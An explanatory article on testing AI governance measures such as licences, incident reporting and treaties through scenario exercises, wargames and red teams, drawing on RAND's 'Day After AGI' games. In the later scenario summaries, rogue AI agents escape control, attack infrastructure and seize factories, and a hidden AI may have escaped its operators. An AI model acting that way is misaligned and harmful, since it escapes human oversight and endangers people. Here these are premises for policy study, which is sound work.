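# Testing AI governance measures with scenario exercises, wargames and red teams

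## What does it mean to test a governance measure in an exercise?

A governance measure is a rule, institution, agreement or plan for controlling how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Examples include a licence that a company must hold before it trains a large model and a treaty between states. An exercise is a structured session in which people respond to an imagined situation. To test a measure in an exercise, organisers place it in an imagined future, give people roles, and watch how they comply with, resist or get round it.

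Governments can often try a policy on a small scale first. A health ministry can pilot a vaccination scheme in one region and compare the results with those in another. Nobody can pilot a treaty meant for the last months before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, because the conditions it is written for do not exist yet. Forecasts are only a partial substitute. They usually describe the path that the forecaster thinks most likely, and a measure drafted for that path may do badly on another. They also tend to leave out how people will react to the measure itself. Olejniczak, Wolański and Widawski (2018), in *Regulation crash-test*, point out that most methods for predicting such reactions assume people with fixed preferences who calculate well. Real officials and companies use rules of thumb, misread new rules and respond to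 each other's moves, and an exercise with human players can capture some of this.

### Wargames, tabletop exercises, scenarios and red teams

A wargame is an exercise in which opposing teams make decisions that change what happens next. A scenario is a written description of a possible future that the players accept as fact. A tabletop exercise is a discussion, usually lasting a few hours, in which a group works through a scenario. In scenario planning, which doesn't require opposing players, an organisation writes several scenarios and asks how its plans would fare in each.

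Practitioners use terms such as "wargame" loosely. In *Building a Pipeline of Wargaming Talent* (2018), Elizabeth Bartels, then an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, counted as wargames both computerised tactics sessions for junior soldiers and discussions among senior decision-makers about a developing crisis. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the tabletop exercise as a mid-sized wargame. In the smaller decision game, players spend an hour or two answering questions about a prompt, and their answers usually don't affect the story. A full-scale wargame runs for days and can take a year to plan. When testing a measure, it matters more that decisions have consequences than how large the game is. If a company's attempt to hide a training run has no effect on the game, the players learn nothing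 about whether inspectors would have caught it.

A red team is a group told to find how a plan fails or how someone could evade it. In AI, the term more often refers to people who attack a model by sending it prompts or setting it tasks until it does something its developer wanted to prevent. They can see whether an attack on the model worked and repeat it many times. A red team attacking a policy has only a text and some knowledge of the institutions that would carry it out. Suppose the team proposes that a company could avoid needing a licence by splitting one large training run between two subsidiaries. The team can't run this to see whether it works, so somebody has to judge whether the lawyers would permit it, whether the engineering would work and whether the regulator would notice. An exercise is one way to get that judgement, since one player can try the trick while another tries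 to stop it.

The practice began with Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame"), which the Prussian officer Georg von Reisswitz presented to his king in 1824. Two teams wrote orders for imaginary troops, and an umpire moved the pieces on a map and worked out the losses with dice and tables. In 1876 General Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping the tables and letting the umpire decide from experience. Designers still argue over whether to rely on rules or judgement. By the 1950s researchers at RAND had applied the method to diplomacy. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) wrote that one of its benefits was that it could test a strategy before it was used in the real world. Herman Kahn, also at RAND, helped pioneer written scenarios in the 1960s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell made them famous in business by using them to get through the 1973 oil crisis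 better than its competitors.

### Four kinds of policy game

In 2020 Bartels divided games that inform policy into four kinds, according to what the organisers want to learn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise the four kinds. The AI examples here are illustrations, except for those that refer to a real exercise.

A system exploration game draws out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop. Organisers might tell chip engineers, diplomats and laboratory staff that a foreign state has stolen an advanced model, then record what each expects to happen next. RAND's crisis exercises on AGI are roughly of this kind, as is Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to advanced AI, although its designers built it mainly for teaching.

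In an alternative conditions game, the organisers change something about the situation and compare the decisions players make. For example, six groups might face the same AI-driven attack on a power grid, with three told immediately who launched it and the other three never told. If only the informed groups retaliate, knowing who attacked probably affects the decision, though six groups provide only limited evidence.

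In an innovation game, players look for options that break with current practice. For instance, they might be told to contain a model that is copying itself across rented servers, but forbidden to use any power the government already has.

An evaluation game judges what the participants do against a standard. For example, a regulator's staff could receive reports of a dangerous system piece by piece, and the organisers could check whether they order a shutdown within a day. The other three kinds of game have no built-in standard. A treaty may come up in one of them, and the players may like it or abandon it, but the design doesn't define what would count as the treaty working.

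Even the evaluation game is an imperfect fit for testing a measure, because it assesses the players' conduct. A regulator's skill or slowness can hide whether the rule itself is good. Organisers who want to learn about the rule have to give it to more than one group, or at least ask afterwards whether the result came from the text or from the person applying it.

Exercises can serve three purposes, which readers of their results often confuse. The first is to find out what decision-makers say they need. If ministers leave a session asking for better monitoring of data centres, that is evidence of what they want, but the monitoring might still fail. The second is to explore how events could unfold. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude from years of running Intelligence Rising that good outcomes almost always require coordination between competitors. That is a reason to draft an agreement,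 but it doesn't show whether a particular draft would produce the coordination. The third is to test whether a particular measure helps. Olejniczak and colleagues distinguish games for teaching from games for testing and call the second group "quite rare". Their best-known example is the Rubber Windmill, a game that tested the Thatcher government's plan for restructuring Britain's National Health Service.

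The question organisers start with strongly influences which purpose the exercise serves. *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, an article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, advises sponsors that broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses. On this account, even a focused game gives its sponsor a hypothesis rather than a conclusion. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, similarly says that wargames can show how and why an outcome came about but do not predict what will happen.

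### A rule tested in a game: Polish rural buses

The clearest published example of such a test concerns rural bus services in Poland rather than AI. Those services were collapsing. Passengers fell from 685 million in 2004 to 319 million in 2016, and about a fifth of parishes had no public bus. Bus companies had been free to choose their routes, but a draft law would have let local authorities decide which routes should exist and award contracts for them. Olejniczak and colleagues built a board game of the system and played it in October 2017 with five local officials and five people from bus companies, each in a role that matched their real job.

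On the first day of the game, the participants played two rounds under the existing law. On the second and last day, they played two more under the draft, with those two rounds standing for two years. Access to remote villages improved under the draft, without the extra money that some parties had said it would need. Local authorities had been paying for school buses that other passengers could not board, and once they had to plan contracts for the whole area, they put the children on public buses instead. Even the experts who criticised the law had not expected this to matter so much.

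The game also revealed a problem with the bidding. Operators bid low for the first contracts because they feared being shut out of the market. Once they had covered their fixed costs, they began to bid high, withdraw offers and sometimes agree prices with one another. Some authorities had to repeat the tender or pay far above the market price, and under the new rules an area without a signed contract had no public service. The legislators had worried about other issues, such as how to bundle profitable lines with unprofitable ones, but these made little difference in the game.

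### Five requirements

The Polish game has most of what a test needs. The minimum is as follows.

1. A specified measure. "Government should license AI" is too vague to test, because the players or the umpire will fill the gaps, each in their own way. The Polish designers reproduced the tender procedure as faithfully as they could, since the law would change it, and simplified things that the law left alone, such as the running costs of a bus.

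2. A set of futures. One imagined future shows how a measure does in that future only. Frank and Bartels (2022), in *Adaptive Engagement for Undergoverned Spaces*, a collection on long-term competition between states, include three chapters on choosing options for their robustness, meaning acceptable performance across many possible conditions, instead of relying on a prediction. The chapters cover uncertainty about the facts, about how the world works and about how to value the results. AI policy has plenty of each.

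3. Players with reasons to resist or evade. The collusion appeared because people who run bus companies were trying to make money. Enbaye et al. (2024), in *Gaming the Political Economy of Conflict*, a guide to simulation games, make the general point that games bring out the incentives and constraints of actors who face an outside intervention. A room full of people who support AI licensing would probably produce a smooth run and very little information.

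4. A criterion fixed beforehand. Without one, organisers can find some success in almost any story. The Polish lawmakers wanted to get rid of "white spots", places with little or no public transport, so the designers had to put remote and unprofitable villages on the board. A game about AI licences likewise needs somewhere to train a model out of sight, or else the licence cannot fail. How to turn a criterion into a score is a separate problem.

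5. A comparison without the measure. If a run ends in disaster under a treaty, it matters a great deal whether the same future ends in disaster anyway. The first day in Poland supplied this baseline. It also let the researchers check whether the players behaved under the existing law as they did in real life.

The Polish game falls short on the second requirement, since it tried the law in one region under one set of conditions. The same ten people played both days, which weakens the comparison. None had played a simulation game before, and by the second day they knew the board and each other, so some of the price-fixing may have come from practice rather than the new law. A second group that began with the draft law would have helped to separate the two effects. The finding about school buses seems less likely to be a result of practice, because it follows from a duty in the law that every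 authority had to meet.

### Three invented measures

Three invented measures can show how the requirements apply to AI. They are simpler than any real bill, but each specifies a duty, who bears it and a power to enforce it. Two refer to training, in which a developer runs an enormous number of calculations to produce a model. Regulators can count those calculations.

| Measure | What it requires | Who has reason to evade it | What it depends on |
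|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A company needs a regulator's permission to train a model above a set threshold of computing | A company that expects refusal, or a delay that lets a competitor overtake it | Dangerous models need more computing than the threshold, and the regulator can see who is using that much |
| Reporting | Companies must report serious incidents, and the regulator can order them to shut a system down | A company that fears bad publicity or the loss of its main product | Somebody notices the incident and reports it while a shutdown can still work |
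| Treaty | States cap the computing used for training on their territory and admit foreign inspectors | A state that believes it is ahead, or suspects that another state is cheating | The states that matter have joined, and inspectors can find the large data centres |

Testing all three measures in three futures takes nine runs, where a run is one group playing the game once. Each future also needs a run with no measure in force, which brings the total to twelve. Repeating runs to see whether a different group would behave differently would add more. A full-scale wargame takes months to prepare, so few organisers could manage twelve, and a test on this plan would probably have to use shorter games that share most of their materials.

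The last column of the table is relevant to deciding which futures to write. If dangerous training needs a vast data centre in every future the organisers choose, the Licence will pass without being challenged.

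## How are the futures chosen and fixed?

To choose the futures, a designer first lists what must be true of the world for each measure to work. The last column of the table above is a first draft of that list for the three invented measures. RAND has long used a similar method, assumption-based planning, in which planners look for assumptions that would make a plan fail if they proved false. They also choose signposts, events that would warn them that an assumption is failing.

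Such a list soon becomes too long to use. For *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, researchers began with 25 parameters, features of the world that could go more than one way and would change important decisions about AI. They kept nine. The usual rule is to keep the conditions that are both uncertain and decisive. *Scenario Toolkit*, a collection of programs for brainstorming sessions, includes one that plots each "driving force" on those two dimensions. The designer can put conditions that matter but are hardly in doubt into every future as background, and leave out uncertain ones that wouldn't change how any measure performs.

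The Centre also wanted parameters that were causally independent. It dropped public backlash, for example, because a backlash would matter mainly by halting the growth of models or making a treaty more likely. It kept a parameter for whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, had agreed binding limits on powerful models. That parameter makes sense in a general-purpose set, but a test of the Treaty would have to leave it out, because an agreement can't be both the measure under test and a background condition.

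The next step is to combine the conditions and discard the combinations that make no sense. Nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 combinations, and the Centre's researchers checked pairs and triplets of conditions for any that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They ruled out a US-China arms race without automated AI research because they thought governments would not make AI a security priority without the rapid gains that such automation brings. They also ruled out futures with no international agreement, one developer at least a year ahead of all others, and an American lead over China of less than a year. The last two conditions conflict if the leading developer is American but arguably not if it is Chinese, so the deletion may have removed a future that Western planners would want to consider. The Centre deserves credit for publishing its deletions, which allows outsiders to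 challenge them.

The researchers grouped what remained into about ten storylines and then produced five scenarios, several of which have alternative endings. They revised some of the scenarios after outside experts reviewed them. In the first draft of the arms race scenario, they assumed that the race would end in acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that a long standoff was also possible, so the researchers wrote both endings.

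Finally, the writers have to give each future the same level of detail. The Centre wrote its scenarios year by year and projected the same two quantities in each: the computing used in the largest training run and the extent to which AI had automated AI research. If a scenario had no powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), the Centre explained why. If one future has less detail than the others, its players have to invent facts that other teams receive in their briefing, which makes the runs harder to compare.

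### Crossing two axes or many

The simplest grid combines two conditions, each with two possible values, to give four futures. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI, calls such conditions "strategic parameters" and notes that they can have more than two values. For example, three possible dates for AGI combined with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe give nine scenarios. The group estimates that people can reason directly through a grid of up to about four to six parameters.

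In a study of EU competition law that Convergence Analysis reviews, Hua and Belfield ended up with 486 combinations of variables, so they examined most of the variables one at a time. This misses combined effects. For example, someone might prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, but prefer the earlier date if safety turned out to be easy. The Licence could have a similar problem. A regulator might cope with fast progress when it has three companies to watch, and with open models when they improve slowly, but not with open models that improve quickly.

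Another study that Convergence Analysis reviews, by Kilian and colleagues, listed 14 parameters with more than 15 million combinations. Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts about each parameter and used a computer to reduce the forecasts to four clusters, which became their scenarios. Convergence Analysis warns that these scenarios predict the future only as well as the experts do. A reader who replied to *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, the same essay on another forum, thought that the clusters could do better than the raw forecasts, because experts who disagree about when AGI will arrive may still agree about what would follow. The reader's point seems more useful for building an exercise, since players need a believable chain of consequences more than the right date.

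### Scenario discovery

With any of these grids, the designer picks the futures before knowing where the measure fails. Lempert (2020), a RAND researcher, lists bias, surprise and irrelevance to the decision among the weaknesses of scenarios chosen by experts. Scenario discovery reverses the order. Analysts build a computer model and use it to test one policy under many combinations of uncertain conditions, which Lempert says takes thousands to millions of runs. They record every case in which the policy misses a preset target, which *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) calls a "vulnerable case". An algorithm then searches for a short description of the conditions those cases share, and this description becomes the scenario. Lempert's example is a regional transport plan for Sacramento, where planners had to improve mobility and equity while meeting strict greenhouse gas targets.

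An invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose analysts run a model of the Licence 1,000 times and it fails in 200. A common algorithm, the patient rule induction method (PRIM), looks for a "box", which is a range of values for a few of the conditions. It might pick out the runs in which training costs fall by more than 90% in three years and the regulator can see fewer than half of the country's data centres. If 150 runs fit that description and 120 of them are failures, then:

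- density, the share of runs in the box that fail, is 120/150, or 80%;
- coverage, the share of all failures that the box contains, is 120/200, or 60%.

A smaller box often has higher density and lower coverage. *Scenario discovery* (2025), a set of course slides, adds interpretability as a third goal but describes it as highly subjective. A box with nine conditions might fit the failures better, but players wouldn't remember a briefing based on it.

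The method needs a great many runs, especially when the model has many inputs. *REDS* (2019) describes training a statistical model on a few simulations and using it in place of the rest, and reports that this needed 75% fewer simulations on average for scenarios of similar quality. This helps when the simulation is slow, but it still requires a credible simulation, and a model of how ministries and AI companies would behave under a new treaty is hard to build and harder to check. RAND has come fairly close with a model of blocs that compete in AI technology, deployment, and hardware and capital. Its researchers ran the model under a range of assumptions and found conditions in which the gap between blocs closes and others in which it grows irreversibly. But the model is about economic advantage and doesn't test a particular rule.

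Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) interviewed experts for *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*. The experts found traditionally chosen scenarios easier to understand and more useful for scoping a problem, but preferred model-derived ones for weighing trade-offs and choosing between options. Players often have to absorb a future in the first half hour of a session, so traditional scenarios probably suit them better. A designer could still use a rough model, even a spreadsheet, to see which conditions make a measure fail before writing any scenarios.

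### RAND's eight outcomes of AGI

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) crosses two levels of centralisation in AGI development with four geopolitical outcomes.

| | AGI strengthens the US | AGI strengthens US adversaries | AGI weakens both | AGI development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
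| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The researchers drafted the scenarios from existing literature and revised them after 26 interviews. They chose futures for their impact rather than their probability and don't claim to cover every possible future. Most interviewees were AI experts, so the scenarios may lean towards technical factors and miss what those experts overlook.

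Each scenario has a short story followed by the assumptions behind it. The coalition of democracies, for example, assumes that allies will cooperate to restrict chips and that developers will make AGI reliable. It also assumes that technical leadership is worth having, though a country that follows quickly might get most of the benefits. For each assumption, an organiser can ask what a measure would do if that assumption were false.

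The eight scenarios are flawed as a set for testing measures, though, because one of their axes is an outcome. In the coalition scenario, the US and its allies have already restricted their rivals' access to chips and agreed a joint approach to governing AGI. A team testing the Treaty there would start after much of the hard work was over. In The Corked Bottle, development has already stopped, so a cap on training would have little effect. Pavel and colleagues wanted to broaden policymakers' thinking, and outcomes are a reasonable axis for that. They also acknowledge that the axes are "not fully independent", since political decisions affect who develops AGI and vice versa. An organiser could still use the set by keeping the opening conditions and cutting each story before its outcome.

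Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* derives eight worlds from three questions: whether AI progress will accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau, whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or planning to imitate later. None of these is a final result, so this set of worlds is closer to what a test needs. But China's strategy is a decision, so in a game with a Chinese team, the players should make it themselves.

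### Slow, Race and Spread

The three invented measures depend mostly on how fast AI improves and who can get hold of the most capable systems. The speed of improvement determines how long regulators and inspectors have to act, and access determines how many people they have to watch. The Centre for Future Generations placed its five scenarios on nearly the same axes, but cautioned that it had not defined them precisely.

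Crossing slow or fast progress with concentrated or open access gives four futures. The worked example keeps three of them.

| | Slow | Race | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Models improve a little each year, and most experts expect AGI in more than ten years | AI does much of the research on its successors, and most experts expect AGI within two years | Same as Race |
| Who has the strongest models | Four companies in allied countries | One state-backed project in each of two rival states | Anyone who can rent a few hundred chips |
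| Computing needed to train a dangerous model | Far above the Licence threshold | Far above the Licence threshold | Below the Licence threshold |
| What an inspector can find | A few large, known data centres | Large data centres, some of them secret | Thousands of ordinary servers |

Each measure now faces both favourable and unfavourable conditions. The Licence has its best chance in Slow. In Race, the regulator belongs to a government that wants to win, and in Spread, dangerous training falls below the threshold. Reporting depends on time, which is short in both fast futures. The Treaty's inspectors have something to examine in Slow and Race, but states in Slow may see little reason to accept them. These are only the designer's expectations, and the players may prove them wrong.

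The organisers drop the fourth future, slow progress with open access, because it would raise the total from twelve runs to sixteen. Without it, open access appears only in combination with fast progress. If the Licence fails in Spread, the organisers won't know whether it failed because anyone could train a dangerous model or because everything happened too fast. Leaving out a future can also change which measure looks robust. Reporting, for example, might do best in the missing future, where many users could notice an incident and officials would have time to act, although no shutdown order can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

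The Centre for Future Generations similarly left out a future with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. It said it did so "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more for policy and the set had to stay manageable. Readers who see open models only alongside a disaster may conclude that the models cause it. A simple check on the worked example would be to take the measure that did worst in Spread and play it once in the slow, open future.

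### Why every team gets the same future

Organisers keep a future the same for every team by giving them all the same text and the same answers to factual questions. They usually fix the starting conditions and outside events, and leave the consequences of the players' decisions open. If each team invented its own future and one team's Licence worked better, nobody could tell whether the measure or the setting was the reason.

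The drawback is that players cannot escape the designer's assumptions. In Spread, the briefing sets the computing needed to train a dangerous model below the Licence threshold. A run of Spread cannot provide evidence that the Licence misses small training runs, because the designer decided that in advance. It can still show whether the regulator notices the gap, what the regulator tries next and who opposes a lower threshold.

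Fixing too much can also hide a measure's benefits. If the designer fixes the pace of progress in Race whatever the players do, the Treaty's cap on computing can't slow progress even when both states comply. It is better to fix the pace that would hold without any measure and let the umpire change it when a measure takes effect. The baseline run keeps the original pace.

Some players will think that a premise is wrong, and experts in particular may spend the session arguing about it. The organisers can ask players beforehand to write down which assumption they reject, have them play the common version anyway, and afterwards ask what they would have done differently. If several players reject the same assumption, the exercise is worth repeating with that assumption changed. A red team can also write a new future aimed at a measure's weakest assumption, but runs that use it need a separate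 label so that nobody mistakes them for part of the original set.

### Anchoring and the pull of a detailed story

People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African. The median guess was 25 among those who saw a 10 and 45 among those who saw a 65. A briefing that puts AGI two years away could anchor players in the same way, and they may still be using that date when they give policy advice a month later.

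A scenario combines many details, and each one also makes the whole story less probable, though often more convincing. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Other forecasters estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension. The combined event can't be more likely than the suspension alone, yet its average estimate was more than three times as high.

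Vivid writing is still useful because a good story can make people take a strange possibility seriously. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Organisers can limit the side effects of vivid writing by recording players' expectations before they read anything and by giving different groups the futures in a different order. They can also describe every future in equal detail, so that none seems more credible just because it is longer, and put a plain list of assumptions beside each story, as RAND does in its set.

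The Centre for Future Generations decided against attaching likelihoods to its five scenarios, so that readers would consider each one on its own terms. This avoids false precision, but readers may supply their own odds or treat all five as equally likely. As Convergence Analysis notes, most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so whoever chooses a strategy usually still has to judge which scenarios are more likely. It would be sensible to get that judgement from people who haven't just spent a day playing through one of the scenarios.

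## What happens in a short crisis exercise?

A test with twelve runs needs a short format. RAND's "Day After AGI", a well-established format for AI, takes two hours. Participants play senior advisers to the US president, hear about an imagined crisis involving advanced AI and decide what to recommend. They then receive more news, usually worse, and have to decide again. Rich Girven of RAND wrote in autumn 2025 that his team had run the format 52 times, using nine scenarios. According to RAND's web page *"Day After" AGI Games*, the total is now in the hundreds.

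### From nuclear weapons to AGI

The name comes from a RAND study for the US Air Force after the Cold War. In *"The Day After..." Study*, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) wanted to know how the people who prepare defence policy in Washington would think about the spread of nuclear weapons. They wrote four scenarios, set in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia. Teams of 6 to 12 people worked through each crisis in three steps. On "the day of", they responded to a sudden change in the nuclear situation. On "the day after", somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Finally, they went back months or years to "the day before" and considered policies that might have prevented the crisis or limited the damage. After each step they wrote a memo to the president.

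The researchers had considered other methods. A literature review would have covered only people who publish, interviews would have taken too long, and questionnaire answers would have depended too much on the wording. They also considered a two-sided wargame, with one team playing the United States and another playing a new nuclear power. They rejected this and left an opponent out of the Day After format because each game might go in a different direction, which would make the players' strategies hard to compare, and because running the games would distract the researchers from watching them.

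The study identified the main opinions among its participants. Most were inclined to stay out of the Soviet and South Asian crises, while the main schools of thought favoured military action in the Middle East and Korea. Some wanted to explore "virtual abolition", in which the nuclear powers would give up all but a handful of their weapons. Millot and colleagues did not claim that these results were statistically relevant, but they believed they had found the views that would dominate the debate in Washington.

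In 1995 RAND used the method to study attacks on computer networks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes six runs of a scenario in which Iran comes into conflict with the United States and its allies over a threat to Saudi Arabia. The players included people from the telecommunications industry as well as national security officials. This time the researchers proposed a measure to the players, a "minimum essential information infrastructure" made up of the systems, laws, procedures and tax incentives that would keep the country working through a sophisticated attack. The players found the idea very attractive but weren't sure how to achieve it. Molander and colleagues recommended a feasibility study, which was sensible because the players' liking for the idea was no evidence that it would survive an attack.

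### Two turns in two hours

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the current format in detail. RAND runs the series on a platform it calls Infinite Potential. Usually, 10 to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in emergencies. Players don't have to prepare, and each represents the interests of an assigned office without having to imitate anyone who has held it. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion.

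The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future. Players assume that politics and technology are much as they are today, unless the scenario specifies otherwise. In the first turn, an expert briefs them on the crisis and answers questions. They discuss what they want to achieve, consider courses of action that their imaginary staff have prepared, and agree on advice for the president. In the second turn, the expert describes how the crisis has developed, and the players revisit their decisions. RAND writes this development in advance, so the players' decisions don't change it.

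In some runs the facilitator also asks what people could have done before the crisis to prevent it or reduce the harm. RAND calls this backcasting. It closely resembles the "day before" step, which every exercise in the 1993 study included. Making it optional saves time, but participants are most likely to bring up a licence or a treaty during backcasting, because these have to be in force before a crisis starts.

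Notetakers record the discussion. After several runs, analysts compare the notes and make three lists:

- key issues, the judgements on which the players' decisions depended;
- capabilities, the things players wished the government could do;
- playbooks, the plans they wished somebody had written beforehand.

The choice of lists reflects Smith and colleagues' view that the effects of AGI are too large and too uncertain for the US government to handle mainly through rules made in advance. They expect policy to develop through responses to crises and incidents. If they are right, it makes sense to find out which measures officials will choose in a crisis. But this approach gives less attention to measures meant to prevent the crisis, such as the Licence.

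### The Robot Insurgency runs

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Fifty people took part, and the groups differed a good deal.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals (senior leaders) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
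| Junior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

About two-thirds of the players overall were analysts. Nine of the twelve people in the third run were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth had government experience. The officials RAND invited came from the intelligence agencies and the defence, foreign affairs, treasury and commerce departments.

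The first turn begins with a huge cyberattack on computer-controlled machines, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents, programs that act on their own, and that no one controls them. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

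In all four runs, the players spent part of the first turn discussing who had launched the attack, because the right response depended on the answer. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to quickly prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they might want a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. A government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. A wrong guess could also do lasting damage, since a military response to an AI agent's attack might end any hope of Chinese help.

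The players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, which they considered "no-regret" options. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The label seems optimistic, because isolating a data centre harms the people who depend on it, even if the attackers never reached it. The players also didn't know what social and economic effects their emergency measures would have, and asked for estimates.

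In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents, but none was sure how. Ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. One group realised the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks the government would need to organise its response. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public, but neither reached agreement. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy potentially dangerous machines, while others feared vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

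Smith and colleagues concluded that the players' priorities were to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, to make critical infrastructure more resilient, and to have a detailed response plan before the crisis. Players in every run also wanted to set up a back channel to China in advance.

Some of these requests follow almost directly from the scenario. RAND withheld the attacker's identity and then invited the players to discuss attribution, so it isn't surprising that they wanted to identify attackers faster. The government in the first turn is already considering a shutdown of digital systems, and all four groups asked for better ways to shut systems down. The conflict between the possible responses is more informative, because the players could have found one plan that suited every suspect but found only some defensive steps that did. They also explained clearly why attribution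 matters, and other analysts can check their reasoning without rerunning the exercise.

Players in the 1995 runs also worried about not knowing who was attacking, or even whether an attack was under way. But they broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not work as a defence, and some doubted that it was possible. The 2025 players also had doubts about whether the government could do it, but they wanted it to gain the ability. Both groups may have worried about attribution because the problem has lasted for thirty years, or just because designers of cyber exercises like to leave the attacker unnamed.

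### What the other scenarios found

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), another RAND report, describes six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, an American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or slow China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. The recommendations also depended on whether players thought the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage, and on what they took "AGI" to mean. Two hours of discussion can't answer those questions, but it can usefully show that the policy disagreement depends on them.

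*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes the Cyber Surprise scenario. American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that can find and repair software flaws. American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks as the system fixes one flaw after another. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications companies, and Taiwan suffers serious disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points to China, but the cause could also be a third party or an AI that has escaped its operators' control.

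RAND ran this scenario six times in 2025. Many players favoured aggressive action, such as sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Some suggested trying to acquire the model. In Robot Insurgency, players had wanted more information before acting because they were uncertain about the attacker. Here, many were ready to take risks without that information, probably because they thought they would soon lose the chance to act. Similarly, a state that expects to lose its advantage within days may not wait for inspectors under the Treaty.

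*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of an exercise, with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also debated whether it was more useful to restrict AI models or to focus on the people who might misuse them. Someone who prefers to focus on people would see less value in a licence for training models, even one that worked perfectly.

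RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) covers seven runs of one exercise between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China uses online influence campaigns to exploit Americans' anger about job losses and fears about AI safety, and then physically attacks AI infrastructure. The players took a long time to distinguish protest from foreign influence and cyberattack. They thought existing diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be inadequate, and they saw gaps in coordination between the federal government and the states, which might face such a campaign first.

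RAND has also combined results from different scenarios. A 2026 RAND report on loss of control drew on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026 to identify what participants thought they would need if social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse. Robot Insurgency isn't one of the report's five scenarios, even though it is mainly about uncontrolled AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) draws on another 26 games, played between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining programmes or unemployment systems could respond. They also expected income tax receipts to fall just as demand for public spending rose, and feared that a few AI companies might become powerful enough to resist oversight. Competition with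 China made these problems harder, and players found no easy solution, because faster adoption of AI could increase unrest at home while slower adoption could mean falling behind.

Some of the runs in these reports share scenarios, so they can't simply be added up. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* (2026) may add another overlap because it groups games by region.

| Report | Games | When played | Scenarios |
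|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Business and Civil Society; Cyber Surprise; European Energy; Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula; Remote Control |
| Economic and societal effects | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society |
| European games | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Games played in Europe or set there |
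| Societal warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | Societal Warfare |
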